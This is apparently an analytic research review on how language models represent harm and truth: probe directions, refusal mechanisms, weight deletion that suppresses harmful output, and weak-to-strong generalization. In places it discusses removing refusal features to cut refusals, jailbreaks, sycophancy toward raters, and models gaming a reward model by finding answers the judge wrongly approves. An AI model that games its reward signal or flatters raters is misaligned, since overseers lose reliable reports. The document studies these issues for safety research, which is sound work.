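Wang and colleagues describe the loss as 15 to 99 percentage points, although on Dolly it was sometimes as small as 4. Because HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, the figures for these sets are the share of prompts the probe caught using the cut-off it learned from the training data. They don't measure how well the probe would rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

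In the topic example, suppose a probe reads the direction h + t_k for one category. Harmful requests in that category score 5/3 on average and general harmless requests score 0, so the best cut-off is 5/6. Harmful requests in another category score 1, and harmless requests about the probe's own topic score 2/3. Both scores are only 1/6 from the cut-off, compared with 5/6 for the training groups. If the scores are normally distributed with enough noise to give the probe 98% accuracy on its training distribution, it will classify only 66% of each new group correctly. But it will still rank harmful requests from the other category above general harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on new categories even if the harm direction is the same for all of them.

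This may explain part of the contrast with Llorente-Saguer, whose directions from AdvBench separated HarmBench prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.96. But the probes of Wang and colleagues often detected far fewer than 66%, and some detected almost none, so topic alone is not enough.

The form of the prompts may explain much of the rest. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench consists of direct instructions, like most of Alpaca. A probe that learned to separate questions from instructions would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

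In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something benign while preserving their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts recognised only 8–37% of the altered ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence structure, the figure rose to 83–100% on two datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original data, nearly as accurate as the probes.

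Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while almost none of those from Alpaca did. The last character alone predicted the label with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting any directions. Directions read at the last token of an instruction are especially vulnerable to this kind of shortcut.

These results show that probes use whatever separates their training sets, but the models may still have a general representation of harm. The altered prompts don't control for topic either, since bread is unrelated to bombs, but they do control for form. When researchers used them as the harmless examples in Olmo 3 7B, the AUROC of harm directions was near chance in the untrained model and generally rose during training. Without such controls, it was close to 1 from the start. So training seems to produce a harm signal that goes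 beyond the form of the prompts.

### Directions at different tokens and layers

A harm direction also depends on how researchers read the activations. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the usual reading at the template's last token with max pooling, which takes each activation dimension's largest value across all tokens. The harm directions from the two readings were 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of 0.29). Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of 0.6 between harm categories in Qwen2, so the choice of reading can change a direction more than the choice of category does.

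Both directions were still good detectors, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 even when applied to the other kind of reading. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of detectors based on max pooling by at most 0.02 but lowered the AUROC of last-token detectors by 0.19–0.40.

The 73-degree angle between the max-pooled direction and the direction at the template's last token is not evidence that the model has two concepts of harm. A max-pooled vector combines values from different tokens, so it usually does not match any activation the model computed. Researchers also typically find a refusal direction at the template's last token, and Zhao and colleagues had already found that refusal and harmfulness differ, so the angle may partly reflect that difference. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions capture one feature or separate ones.

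The same preprint reports that, within each reading, little of the harm signal remains after the main direction is removed. With max pooling, a new direction fitted after the removal had an average AUROC of only 0.60. This is weaker evidence for a single harm direction than it seems, because removing a difference of means leaves little for any linear probe to use, however many kinds of harm the model distinguishes.

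Post-training can also rotate a harm direction. In three model families, the base and chat models' harm directions differed by 17–39 degrees and transferred almost perfectly between the two versions. In Gemma 3, they differed by 73 degrees. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the Gemma 3 chat model's own direction detected 75% of harmful prompts, but the base model's direction detected only 18% when applied to the chat model.

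Different categories of harm can also become detectable at different layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a direction at each layer and measured how far each prompt's last-token activation lay along it. This score first passed a threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and at about layer 19 for social stereotypes. Jailbreak scores also rose more steadily, increasing in 83% of layer-to-layer steps, compared with 58% for stereotypes.

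The comparison is limited evidence about harm categories. A jailbreak is a way of asking that can be used to request any kind of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt also fitted one direction per layer to all kinds of harm together, so stereotypes may reach the threshold late because this shared direction fits them poorly in earlier layers, where a separate direction for stereotypes might already have worked. A weaker signal would also reach the threshold at a later layer than a stronger one, even if both began at the same layer. The study does show convincingly that sampling error need not be a problem. With a large training set, the directions from different random halves of the data had cosines above 0.97 at every layer.

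Even a single category can have very different directions in early and late layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, studied social media posts about self-harm in four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The average cosine similarity was 0.76–0.92 between directions from neighbouring layers, but 0.14–0.38 between directions from the first and last thirds of the network. The most accurate probes were in the last few layers, but in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the gap between the class averages, relative to the spread within each class, was largest at layer 14 of 28.

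The best probes also performed differently across datasets, with an AUROC of 0.70–0.82 on one collection of posts and 0.92–0.97 on the other. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap partly to figurative language in the first collection, where a post that mentions self-harm may be about a film or a news story. Their direction may also differ more fundamentally from the harmfulness direction, since someone who writes that they want to hurt themselves is not making a harmful request.

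## What different kinds of harm have in common

Suppose a user asks a model to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords. The model may recognise that the request is harmful, may refuse, and if it doesn't, may produce a convincing email. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that further training that led models to accept harmful requests barely changed how they represented harmfulness.

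The evidence for category-specific harm directions is mostly about how models recognize harm. Models could still refuse harmful requests and produce harmful content in much the same way for every category, and those two behaviors determine whether a model is harmless.

### Refusing

The eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues cover more than harm. Six come from requests that break safety or content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Four come from requests the model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability it lacks, or treat it as a person. The last comes from XSTest, the set of prompts with alarming words.

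Averaging their cosines for Gemma-2-9B gives 0.77 among the six safety directions, 0.64 among the four for unanswerable requests, and 0.47 between the two groups. The cosine between hate speech and help with crimes is as high as 0.92. The nearly perpendicular pairs each combine a safety direction with one for unanswerable requests. Refusal directions therefore differ mostly between declining to do harm and admitting a limitation. Refusal looks fairly unified across different kinds of harm, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are more alike across categories (0.89 in one case) than harmfulness directions are (0.6).

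Sampling error can't explain the remaining differences. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly estimated the same direction from different sets of 32 prompts, the estimates had average cosine similarities above 0.95. Subject matter probably isn't the main cause either, because each kind of request covered many subjects. The researchers also rewrote safety prompts as requests on the same subjects that were beyond the model's abilities, then recomputed the direction. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of five other rewritings, three had smaller effects and two had none.

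Steering along the eleven directions had nearly identical effects only when the steering was strong. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 88% of harmless requests with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a moderate strength, it refused 38–40% of harmless requests with the directions for unanswerable requests and 56–82% with the others. All the directions had the same length, so length doesn't explain this difference.

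The direction also influenced the reason the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma said under one direction that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world, and under another that stealing is wrong. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limitations in all of its refusals. With the direction for crimes, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of them. The pattern was weaker in the Llama and Qwen models.

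Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the wording of refusals separately from the decision to refuse. They added the direction for harmful content to questions that Gemma-2-9B already declined, such as requests to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1–2.2. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

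The two kinds of refusal also responded differently when Khindkar and Povarova removed features from the activations. Removing features associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features for those questions cut refusals of them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. They fitted each direction to only ten prompts of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the result suggests that different requests can lead to refusal by partly separate routes, so removing one route leaves the others working, even though adding any refusal direction pushes the model toward refusing.

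Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features common to all eleven kinds. For each kind, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active in refused requests than in answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of the three layers they examined, 878–893 features appeared in all eleven lists. They describe these shared features as a core, accompanied by features for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

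The size of this core may be misleading. The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model activated only about 90 features at a time, so fewer than 1,000 features may have been more active in refusals. The rest of each list could be ties, sorted in the same order every time. The features are also hard to interpret. A language model described one of them as detecting requests for harmful messages in one set of prompts and requests for unsupported media in another. A shared feature may therefore respond to anything the model should decline, harmful or not.

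### Producing harmful content

Even a model that never refused might use separate abilities to write malware and hate speech. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by deleting individual weights, the numbers a model learns during training, from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

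They first collected harmful requests with harmful answers. For each pair, the loss L is −log p(answer | request), so it rises as the model becomes less likely to give the answer. The score of a weight W is

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the pairs. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W). Suppose W is 0.5 and the slope ∂L/∂W is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. A weight with a negative score therefore supports harmful answers, while one with a positive score suppresses them. Methods that ignore the sign would mix up the two.

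Orgad and colleagues then computed scores on ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, to find weights that mattered for general ability. They deleted the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that were also important for ordinary answers. This removed about 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000–80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

They tested the models on a different set of requests about adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how fully it complied and how specific and useful it was. Refusals would hide whether a model could still produce harmful content, so the main tests used conditions in which the intact models often complied.

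Deleting the weights sharply reduced harmfulness in all three models. Deleting an equal number of random weights of similar size had no effect, and deleting the next-ranked weights had a smaller effect. But much of the harmfulness remained in the hardest test, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46. The deletion had worked better on requests resembling those used to find the weights, which suggests that harmful output also depends on weights the method missed.

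Most general abilities declined only slightly after the deletion. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and the largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the models refused more. The damage was greater on harmless subjects close to harmful ones. Llama refused 2% of ordinary questions about financial advice before the deletion and 70% after it. The Qwen models often apologised but then usually answered.

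Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harm share these weights by identifying the weights using one category, deleting them, and testing the model on another category. They excluded requests that belonged to both. For example, they left out malware that steals personal data when testing the malware weights on privacy. Deleting the malware weights also greatly reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. Nearly every pair of categories gave a similar result.

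The sets of weights also overlapped, as measured by the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was substantial between malware and physical harm but close to zero between a harm category and trivia. The length and format of the answers may explain part of this difference, because trivia answers are usually a few words, while harmful answers are longer and often written as steps. Protecting the weights for ordinary instructions reduces this problem, but a better control would compare harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and format.

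The transfer between categories is still the strongest evidence that different kinds of harm have something in common. It is compatible with the evidence for separate harmfulness directions, because a model could recognise malware and hate speech along different directions but use many of the same weights to write both.

Orgad and colleagues claim only that the deleted weights are necessary for producing harmful content. These weights are not sufficient, and so not the whole mechanism of harm, because the model collapses when all the others are set to zero. Writing malware also takes programming ability, and each category of harm may need further weights that the method protected because harmless tasks use them too.

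Harmful output also seems to have no single location in the network. The researchers searched for the smallest run of consecutive layers whose weights affected each behavior as much as the full set did. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough. For harmful output, the run had to include half of the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in either Qwen model.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found weights whose deletion before such training reduced this spread. Deleting weights found with one kind of bad advice often also reduced the spread from another kind, so different subjects share some of these weights. Deleting the weights for answering harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment,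 so volunteering harmful advice seems to depend on other weights.

### Recognition after the weights are gone

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the altered models could still recognise harm by asking them whether requests were harmful and why. The models often refused even these questions, so the researchers suppressed refusals when measuring the answers.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
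|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models could still identify and explain most harm, so deleting the weights had not simply removed their knowledge of harmful subjects. A small amount of retraining on harmful examples also restored much of the harmful output. But recognition got worse in Llama, which labeled almost a third of harmless requests harmful after the deletion. A test limited to harmful requests would have missed this.

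Deleting a model's ability to recognise harm without damaging its other abilities proved harder. In Llama, recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together, so Orgad and colleagues left Llama out of that comparison. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found weights whose deletion destroyed recognition and left explanations of harm mostly intact. But the model then answered "no" to nearly every request, harmful or not, and its average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on a set of general benchmarks, one of which consists of yes/no questions. The deleted weights may have helped the model say "yes" rather than recognise harm.

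The recognition tests did not compare categories either, so they do not show whether the model recognises all kinds of harm in the same way. They do show that recognition is partly separable from production.

### The control with factual knowledge

To check whether the method could isolate any ability, Orgad and colleagues used it to look for weights that supported correct answers to trivia questions, then deleted them. In all three models, they could not reduce factual accuracy without also reducing the ability to produce harmful content, and the two fell roughly in proportion.

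This supports the claim that the method alone does not explain why harmful output is separable. The researchers note that other abilities might be separable too. The contrast may also arise simply because detailed instructions for causing harm require facts, while trivia questions rarely require harmful content, so one would expect damage to factual recall to affect harmful answers more than damage to harmful output affects trivia answers.

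The control provides little evidence about whether a model has a shared truth direction, because recalling that Bhopal is in India is different from representing the statement "Bhopal is in India" as true. A model could store its facts across billions of weights and still represent them all as true along one direction. The control does not test honesty either, because a model that has lost a fact may sincerely give a wrong answer. The closest counterpart to harmful production would be lying. A comparable experiment would look for weights that help a model state what it represents as false, and whose removal would not impair its ability to state what it represents as true.

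### What training contributes

Harmful output was easier to separate from other abilities in models trained to avoid it. Orgad and colleagues deleted different numbers of weights and compared the drop in harmful output with the loss in trivia accuracy. When they let trivia accuracy fall by up to five percentage points, they could reduce harmful output by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 48% in its base version. In the Qwen models, harmful output was nearly as separable in the base versions as in the chat versions, but these base models already refused many requests, perhaps because their training text contained examples of refusal.

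In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of the deletion grew during training. With refusals suppressed and a loss of up to ten points allowed, the deletion reduced harmful output by 39% after the model had learned from example answers. The reduction was 94% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and 96% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The first stage seems to have taught the model mainly to refuse, while preference training also changed how it produced harmful content. In Mistral-7B, which its developers had trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety, the reduction in the same test was only 40%.

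Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. Model size also matters. The separation was absent in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and clearest in the two largest models.

If safety training does cause the separation, the categories may share weights partly because developers usually train against many kinds of harm together and reward much the same response to each. This could lead a model to use the same weights for all of them even if little in its earlier training encouraged it to group them.

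### One refusal for many kinds of harm

A simple model shows how refusal could look unified while recognition remains split. Suppose a model has a separate signal sₖ for each kind of harm, and training has linked each signal to refusal with a strength aₖ. The model refuses when

R = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

is above 0.5. Each signal is 1 for a harmful request of its own kind and, for now, 0 for everything else. If developers train the model on weapons and fraud until both links have a strength of 1, it will refuse every harmful request about either. It will use similar words each time, and steering that raises R directly will produce a refusal whatever the request is about. Anyone who looked only at its behaviour could conclude that it has one concept of harm.

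Now a user makes a request that violates someone's privacy. The privacy signal is 1, so the model detects the harm, but the link from that signal to refusal is still 0. R is therefore 0, and the model answers. Tests on weapons and fraud would not reveal this gap, however many requests they included.

The outcome is less clear-cut when the signals overlap. If a privacy request also scores 0.3 on the weapons signal and 0.3 on the fraud signal, R is 0.6 and the model narrowly refuses. If it scores 0.2 on each, R is 0.4 and the model answers. But the model would also refuse a harmless question about investments that scores 0.3 on both signals. It could therefore refuse new requests based on how much they resemble the training examples rather than how harmful they are.

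Real refusals have some of these weaknesses. Models refuse some harmless questions that contain alarming words, and Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3's refusals depended partly on the chat template's final tokens. Refusal can also fail when a model still recognizes harm, as it did in the models that further training had taught to accept harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. If a new kind of request doesn't trigger refusal, nothing else stops the model from answering.

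This account fits the first stage of Olmo's safety training better than the later ones, since preference training seems to have changed how the model produces harmful content. Because the categories share many of the weights involved, training that changes this process might spread to new kinds of harm better than training that only teaches refusal. The deletion experiments can't test this, because the aligned models had probably already been trained on all five categories. A direct test would train a model against some kinds of harm, then measure whether it refuses the others and whether it can still produce them.

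## Why shared directions might make weak labels go further

If models represent truth in a unified way and harm in a split one, weak labels might elicit honesty more easily than harmlessness. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. Language models represent truth along a few directions that hold across topics and kinds of sentence.
2. They represent harmfulness along many directions, which differ between kinds of harm.
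3. A strong model learns a property more easily from weak labels if the property has few, shared directions.
4. A strong model that has learned to tell true from false, or harmful from harmless, also behaves accordingly.
5. Weak labels for truth and weak labels for harm contain comparable errors.

The evidence supports the claim about truth for plain factual statements, though directions fitted to those statements can fail when a user presses for an answer or a conversation gives the model a role. The evidence only partly supports the claim about harm, because the directions for different kinds of harm overlap considerably, and topic and wording probably account for some of the differences. The other three claims are about training, so measuring directions can't establish whether they are true.

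### Salience

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work best when a concept is salient to the strong model, meaning the model already represents it prominently. They leave a precise definition of salience as an open question, but they tested the idea indirectly in several ways.

If a concept is salient, a prompt may be enough to elicit it. On seven language tasks, prompting with five correctly labelled examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with full training on many of the tasks. To make a concept more salient, Burns and colleagues also trained models to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without showing them which replies people had preferred. When the models then learned those preferences from weak labels, PGR was roughly 10–20 percentage points higher than without the extra step.

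In a third test, linear probes trained on the final layer with correct labels were 72% accurate on average, compared with 82% for fully trained models, so a single direction missed part of what the models could do. The researchers then trained the strong model on weak labels and fitted a new probe with correct labels, which reached 78%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read along one direction, so directions measured before training are only a rough guide to what a model will learn.

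A concept can have a single direction and still not be salient enough. Suppose the activation for a statement contains τt + hu. As before, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let h be +1 if the supervisor would call the statement true and −1 otherwise, and let t and u be perpendicular. If the supervisor is wrong about a share e of both true and false statements, and there are equally many of each, the difference of means between its two labels is

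2(1 − 2e) t + 2u.

On the statements that the supervisor gets wrong, the true ones differ from the false ones by 2t − 2u. The student therefore sides with the truth on these statements only if

(1 − 2e) |t|² > |u|².

If the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, t has to be at least 1.12 times as long as u. Truth has only one direction in this example, but the student still copies the supervisor's mistakes if the supervisor's opinion is more prominent than the truth.

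Burns and colleagues created an extreme version of this situation by stating the supervisor's label in every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. They worry that future models will be very good at predicting human judgements and will learn to give the answer a human would give. Their experiments may understate the problem because they didn't pretrain the strong models to imitate smaller models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

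### Random errors and the number of dimensions

Random errors do little damage to a direction. Suppose half the examples are true, with an average activation of μ₁, and half are false, with an average of μ₀. If someone flips each label with probability e, the examples labelled true average (1 − e)μ₁ + eμ₀ and those labelled false average (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁. The difference is

(1 − 2e)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The flips shrink the difference of means but leave its direction unchanged, so with enough examples the student ranks statements as well as if every label had been correct. At e = 0.25, the difference is half as long but the sampling error is about the same size, so the student needs roughly four times as many labels to estimate the direction equally well.

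The same holds for harm, since random flips shrink every category's contribution by the same factor. Truth's only advantage is then that it requires fewer labels, because all of them can be used to estimate a single shared direction, while eleven unrelated categories would each have only an eleventh of them.

Burns and colleagues used linear probes on science questions to test the effect of random errors in weak labels. When the labels came from a probe that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could copy that probe's mistakes and was little more accurate than the probe. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the probe's, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

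Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, connect weak-to-strong generalization more directly to the number of dimensions. In their theory, the supervisor and the student both fit linear models to fixed features. The supervisor learns from a small set of noisy labels, which gives it errors of its own, and then labels N new examples for the student. Let d_w be the number of dimensions the supervisor's features occupy, d_s the number the student's occupy, and d_o the overlap between the two. The share of the supervisor's variance (the part of its error that comes from the noise in its labels) that remains in the student is

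(d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)) / d_w.

The student copies the supervisor's errors that fall inside the overlap, however many examples it sees, and averages out the others as N grows. Dong and colleagues compare this to identifying a car's make. If the supervisor relies on the car's shape and the student on its logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shape act like random noise in the student's training. In one of their simulations, d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and the overlap is either 10 or 90. With 1,000 weak labels, the formula puts the student's variance at 14.5% of the supervisor's for the smaller overlap and 50.5% for the larger.

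Low dimension helps because the student and supervisor can't share more dimensions than the student uses (d_s). If the student needed only two dimensions and the supervisor used 200, the student would inherit at most about 1% of the supervisor's variance, given enough examples. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that concepts with few directions are easier to elicit.

But d_s counts all the dimensions along which the student's features vary, including topic, sentence length and everything else that differs between examples, not just those of the truth subspace. In their experiment on guessing people's ages from photographs, Dong and colleagues estimated d_s as the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Before Bürger and colleagues subtracted the topic means, their two truth components explained only about 10% of the variance between their groups of statements.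 A model could therefore have a two-dimensional truth subspace and a large d_s, and its d_s might be about as large for a set of harmful requests.

The theory also assumes that both models could represent the task almost perfectly, so nearly all the supervisor's error comes from noise. When Dong and colleagues made the noise about as small as the models' unavoidable errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

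Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a student trained on labels that are barely more accurate than random guessing, with enough parameters to fit every one of them. The correct label depends on one direction, which belongs to a relatively small group along which the strong model's features vary most. They show that under favourable conditions, the student's accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect as the number of weak labels grows. The small correct signal in the labels is consistent, so it adds up along that one direction, while the errors spread over a very large number of directions that hardly affect the score of a new example. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

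This result also favours concepts with a few prominent directions, but it assumes normally distributed features and errors that no single strong direction can explain. Other theories attribute the student's success to greater capacity, heavier regularization or stopping its training early, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). That paper adds a case in which the student has none of these advantages but can still outperform the supervisor, because it has too few weak labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly. All of these are differences between the two models or their training, so they would help with truth and harm alike.

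### Systematic errors

Real supervisors make systematic mistakes rather than random ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a weak model assigns each input one fixed label, so it gets the same kinds of input wrong every time. They explain how a student can still correct these mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 similar requests have the right label and 30 have the wrong one, and the student tends to give similar requests the same label. Copying the 30 mistakes would mean disagreeing with the 70 correct labels, so the student fits its training data better by labelling all 100 correctly.

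Which examples count as similar depends on the student. Lang and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn these two rules and nothing else. A student that uses a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences improves on the rules and does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

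This kind of correction fails when all the similar examples have the wrong label. If a supervisor labels every request that violates someone's privacy as safe, for instance, the student can recognise the harm only through what privacy violations share with other kinds of harm.

To see how much overlap this requires, take the eleven harm categories again, with directions u₁ to u₁₁ of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 between every pair. Half of the prompts are harmless, with an average activation of zero. The other half come in equal numbers from the eleven categories, and the average activation for category k is u_k. The supervisor labels everything correctly except the eleventh category, which it always calls safe. The prompts it calls harmful average (u₁ + … + u₁₀)/10. Those it calls safe contain eleven harmless prompts for every one from the eleventh category, so they average u₁₁/12. A student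 that uses the difference of means learns

w = (u₁ + … + u₁₀)/10 − u₁₁/12.

Requests from a correctly labelled category have an average score of (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10 − 0.6/12 = 0.59 along w. Requests from the mislabelled category score 0.6 − 1/12 = 0.517, which is 88% as much, although the student has only seen them labelled safe. If the cosines are 0.1 instead of 0.6, requests from the mislabelled category score 9% as much as those from a correctly labelled one. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the classes in each category lie four standard deviations apart.

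| Cosine between categories | Average score, correctly labelled category | Average score, mislabelled category | AUROC, mislabelled category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.517 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.017 | 0.54 |

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.6 for one harm category in Qwen2. Eleven directions with that cosine look almost completely separate when measured by effective rank at 95% of the energy, yet the student still ranks the mislabelled requests above harmless ones nearly every time.

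The student does worse if it fits the labels more closely. The difference of means cannot learn an exception for the mislabelled category, but a least-squares probe, which minimizes the squared difference between its scores and the labels, can learn one by giving negative weight to the part of u₁₁ that no other category shares. With a cosine of 0.6 and unlimited data, the mislabelled category then scores 67% as high as the others when the classes are four standard deviations apart, and 10% as high when they are twenty apart. A student that separates the categories more clearly can therefore copy the supervisor's error on that category more exactly.

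Longer training can have a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network learning from a weaker one. With plenty of data, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. When Burns and colleagues used supervisors much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. When the label errors were random instead, accuracy tended to keep improving.

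Truth has fewer directions than harm, but a systematic error can do more damage when the student is learning truth. If the supervisor labels only affirmed statements, all of them correctly, the student learns t_G + t_P, the sum of the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions. Like the early probes trained on such statements, it would do no better than chance on negated statements if the two vectors are equally long, and would rank false ones above true ones if t_P is longer, as in Vicidomini's Qwen model.

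Now suppose the supervisor labels both kinds of statement, in equal numbers, but gets a share f of the negated ones wrong. The direction the student learns is proportional to

(1 − f) t_G + f t_P.

A supervisor that always ignores the word "not" has an f of 1, and its student learns only t_P. For smaller values of f, the student ranks negated statements correctly only if (1 − f)|t_G|² is greater than f|t_P|². If the two vectors are equally long, f must be below 0.5. With the lengths implied by Vicidomini's measurements, f must be below about 0.29, so a supervisor that is right about 70% of negated statements would produce a student that scores the false ones slightly higher than the true ones.

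In this case, fitting the labels more closely helps. A least-squares probe adjusts for the greater length of t_P, and if the noise is small, it ranks negated statements correctly whenever the supervisor labels more than half of them correctly. But if the supervisor labels only affirmed statements, no fitting method can distinguish the two truth directions.

So having few directions doesn't by itself make weak labels generalize. In the harm example, the correctly labelled categories led the student to something that the mislabelled category shared. In the truth example, labels on affirmed statements led it to a mixture of t_G and t_P.

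Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this for a simple kind of student. It learns by projecting the labels onto the subspace of functions that it can represent, in the way that a linear regression finds the closest fit its features allow. Let e_in be the part of the supervisor's error that lies inside this subspace, and e_out the part outside it. Let A be the squared error that the student would make even with correct labels. Then

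supervisor's squared error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

student's squared error = |e_in|² + A.

The student inherits everything in e_in and filters out e_out, so it beats the supervisor only if |e_out|² is greater than A. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because only in the second can the student represent the direction of the larger error.

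Having few dimensions would be an advantage if the student could represent only the truth directions, because it would then filter out almost every error that didn't lie along them. But a fully trained language model can represent far more than truth, including topic, negation and perhaps the supervisor's opinion, so many of the supervisor's errors will lie inside the subspace it can represent.

Collecting more weak labels doesn't remove errors of this kind. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the strong model mixes the same underlying concepts in different proportions before and after ideal training, and that the supervisor's labels are biased. Under these assumptions, it proves that training on the labels leaves an error that doesn't shrink to zero, however much data there is. Having the strong model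 rewrite the labels first (label refinement) doesn't solve the problem either. The paper describes a method that would, but the method is idealized and may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its summary of recent theory that weak labels may carry no information about a distinction the supervisor can't represent. For example, if a supervisor can't tell a privacy violation from an ordinary request for someone's address, its labels may not help the student tell them apart.

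### From judgement to behaviour

The abilities that Burns and colleagues would like to elicit from a very capable model include safety, meaning judging whether an AI system's behaviour endangers people's lives or well-being, and honesty, meaning judging whether a statement is true or false. But a model can judge a statement correctly without reporting its judgement honestly.

To turn the judgement into behaviour, Burns and colleagues suggest using the trained judge as a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, or asking it questions. The first option assumes that the judge still works after another model has trained against it. That model may learn to score highly by finding false answers or harmful content that the judge wrongly approves. Burns and colleagues list this assumption and leave testing it to future work.

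Pandey's results on sycophancy and Zhao and colleagues' results on accepted harmful requests show that models don't always act on what they represent. Steering toward truth also has weak and inconsistent effects.

Developers could instead train the behaviour directly by rewarding replies that human raters approve of. Suppose the raters are wrong about 10% of the questions to which the model knows the answer. An honest model would win their approval on 90% of these questions, while a model that tells them what they already believe would win it on all of them. Likewise, if raters mistake 10% of harmful requests for harmless ones, they will object when the model refuses those, so a model that predicts their verdicts will do better than one that refuses every harmful request. In both cases, the mistaken labels reward the wrong behaviour, however many directions the model uses to represent the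 property.

A shared truth direction could still make honest behaviour spread more widely. In the earlier model of refusal, training had to link each harm signal to refusal separately, so the model might not refuse a kind of harm missing from training. If truth has a single signal, training could link it just once to what the model says, and the link would work for every topic. This is probably the strongest reason to expect honesty to generalize better. But Ying and colleagues' probes for plain facts missed lies told to please the user. If the link depends on the same directions as those probes, it would fail in the situations where honesty is most in doubt.

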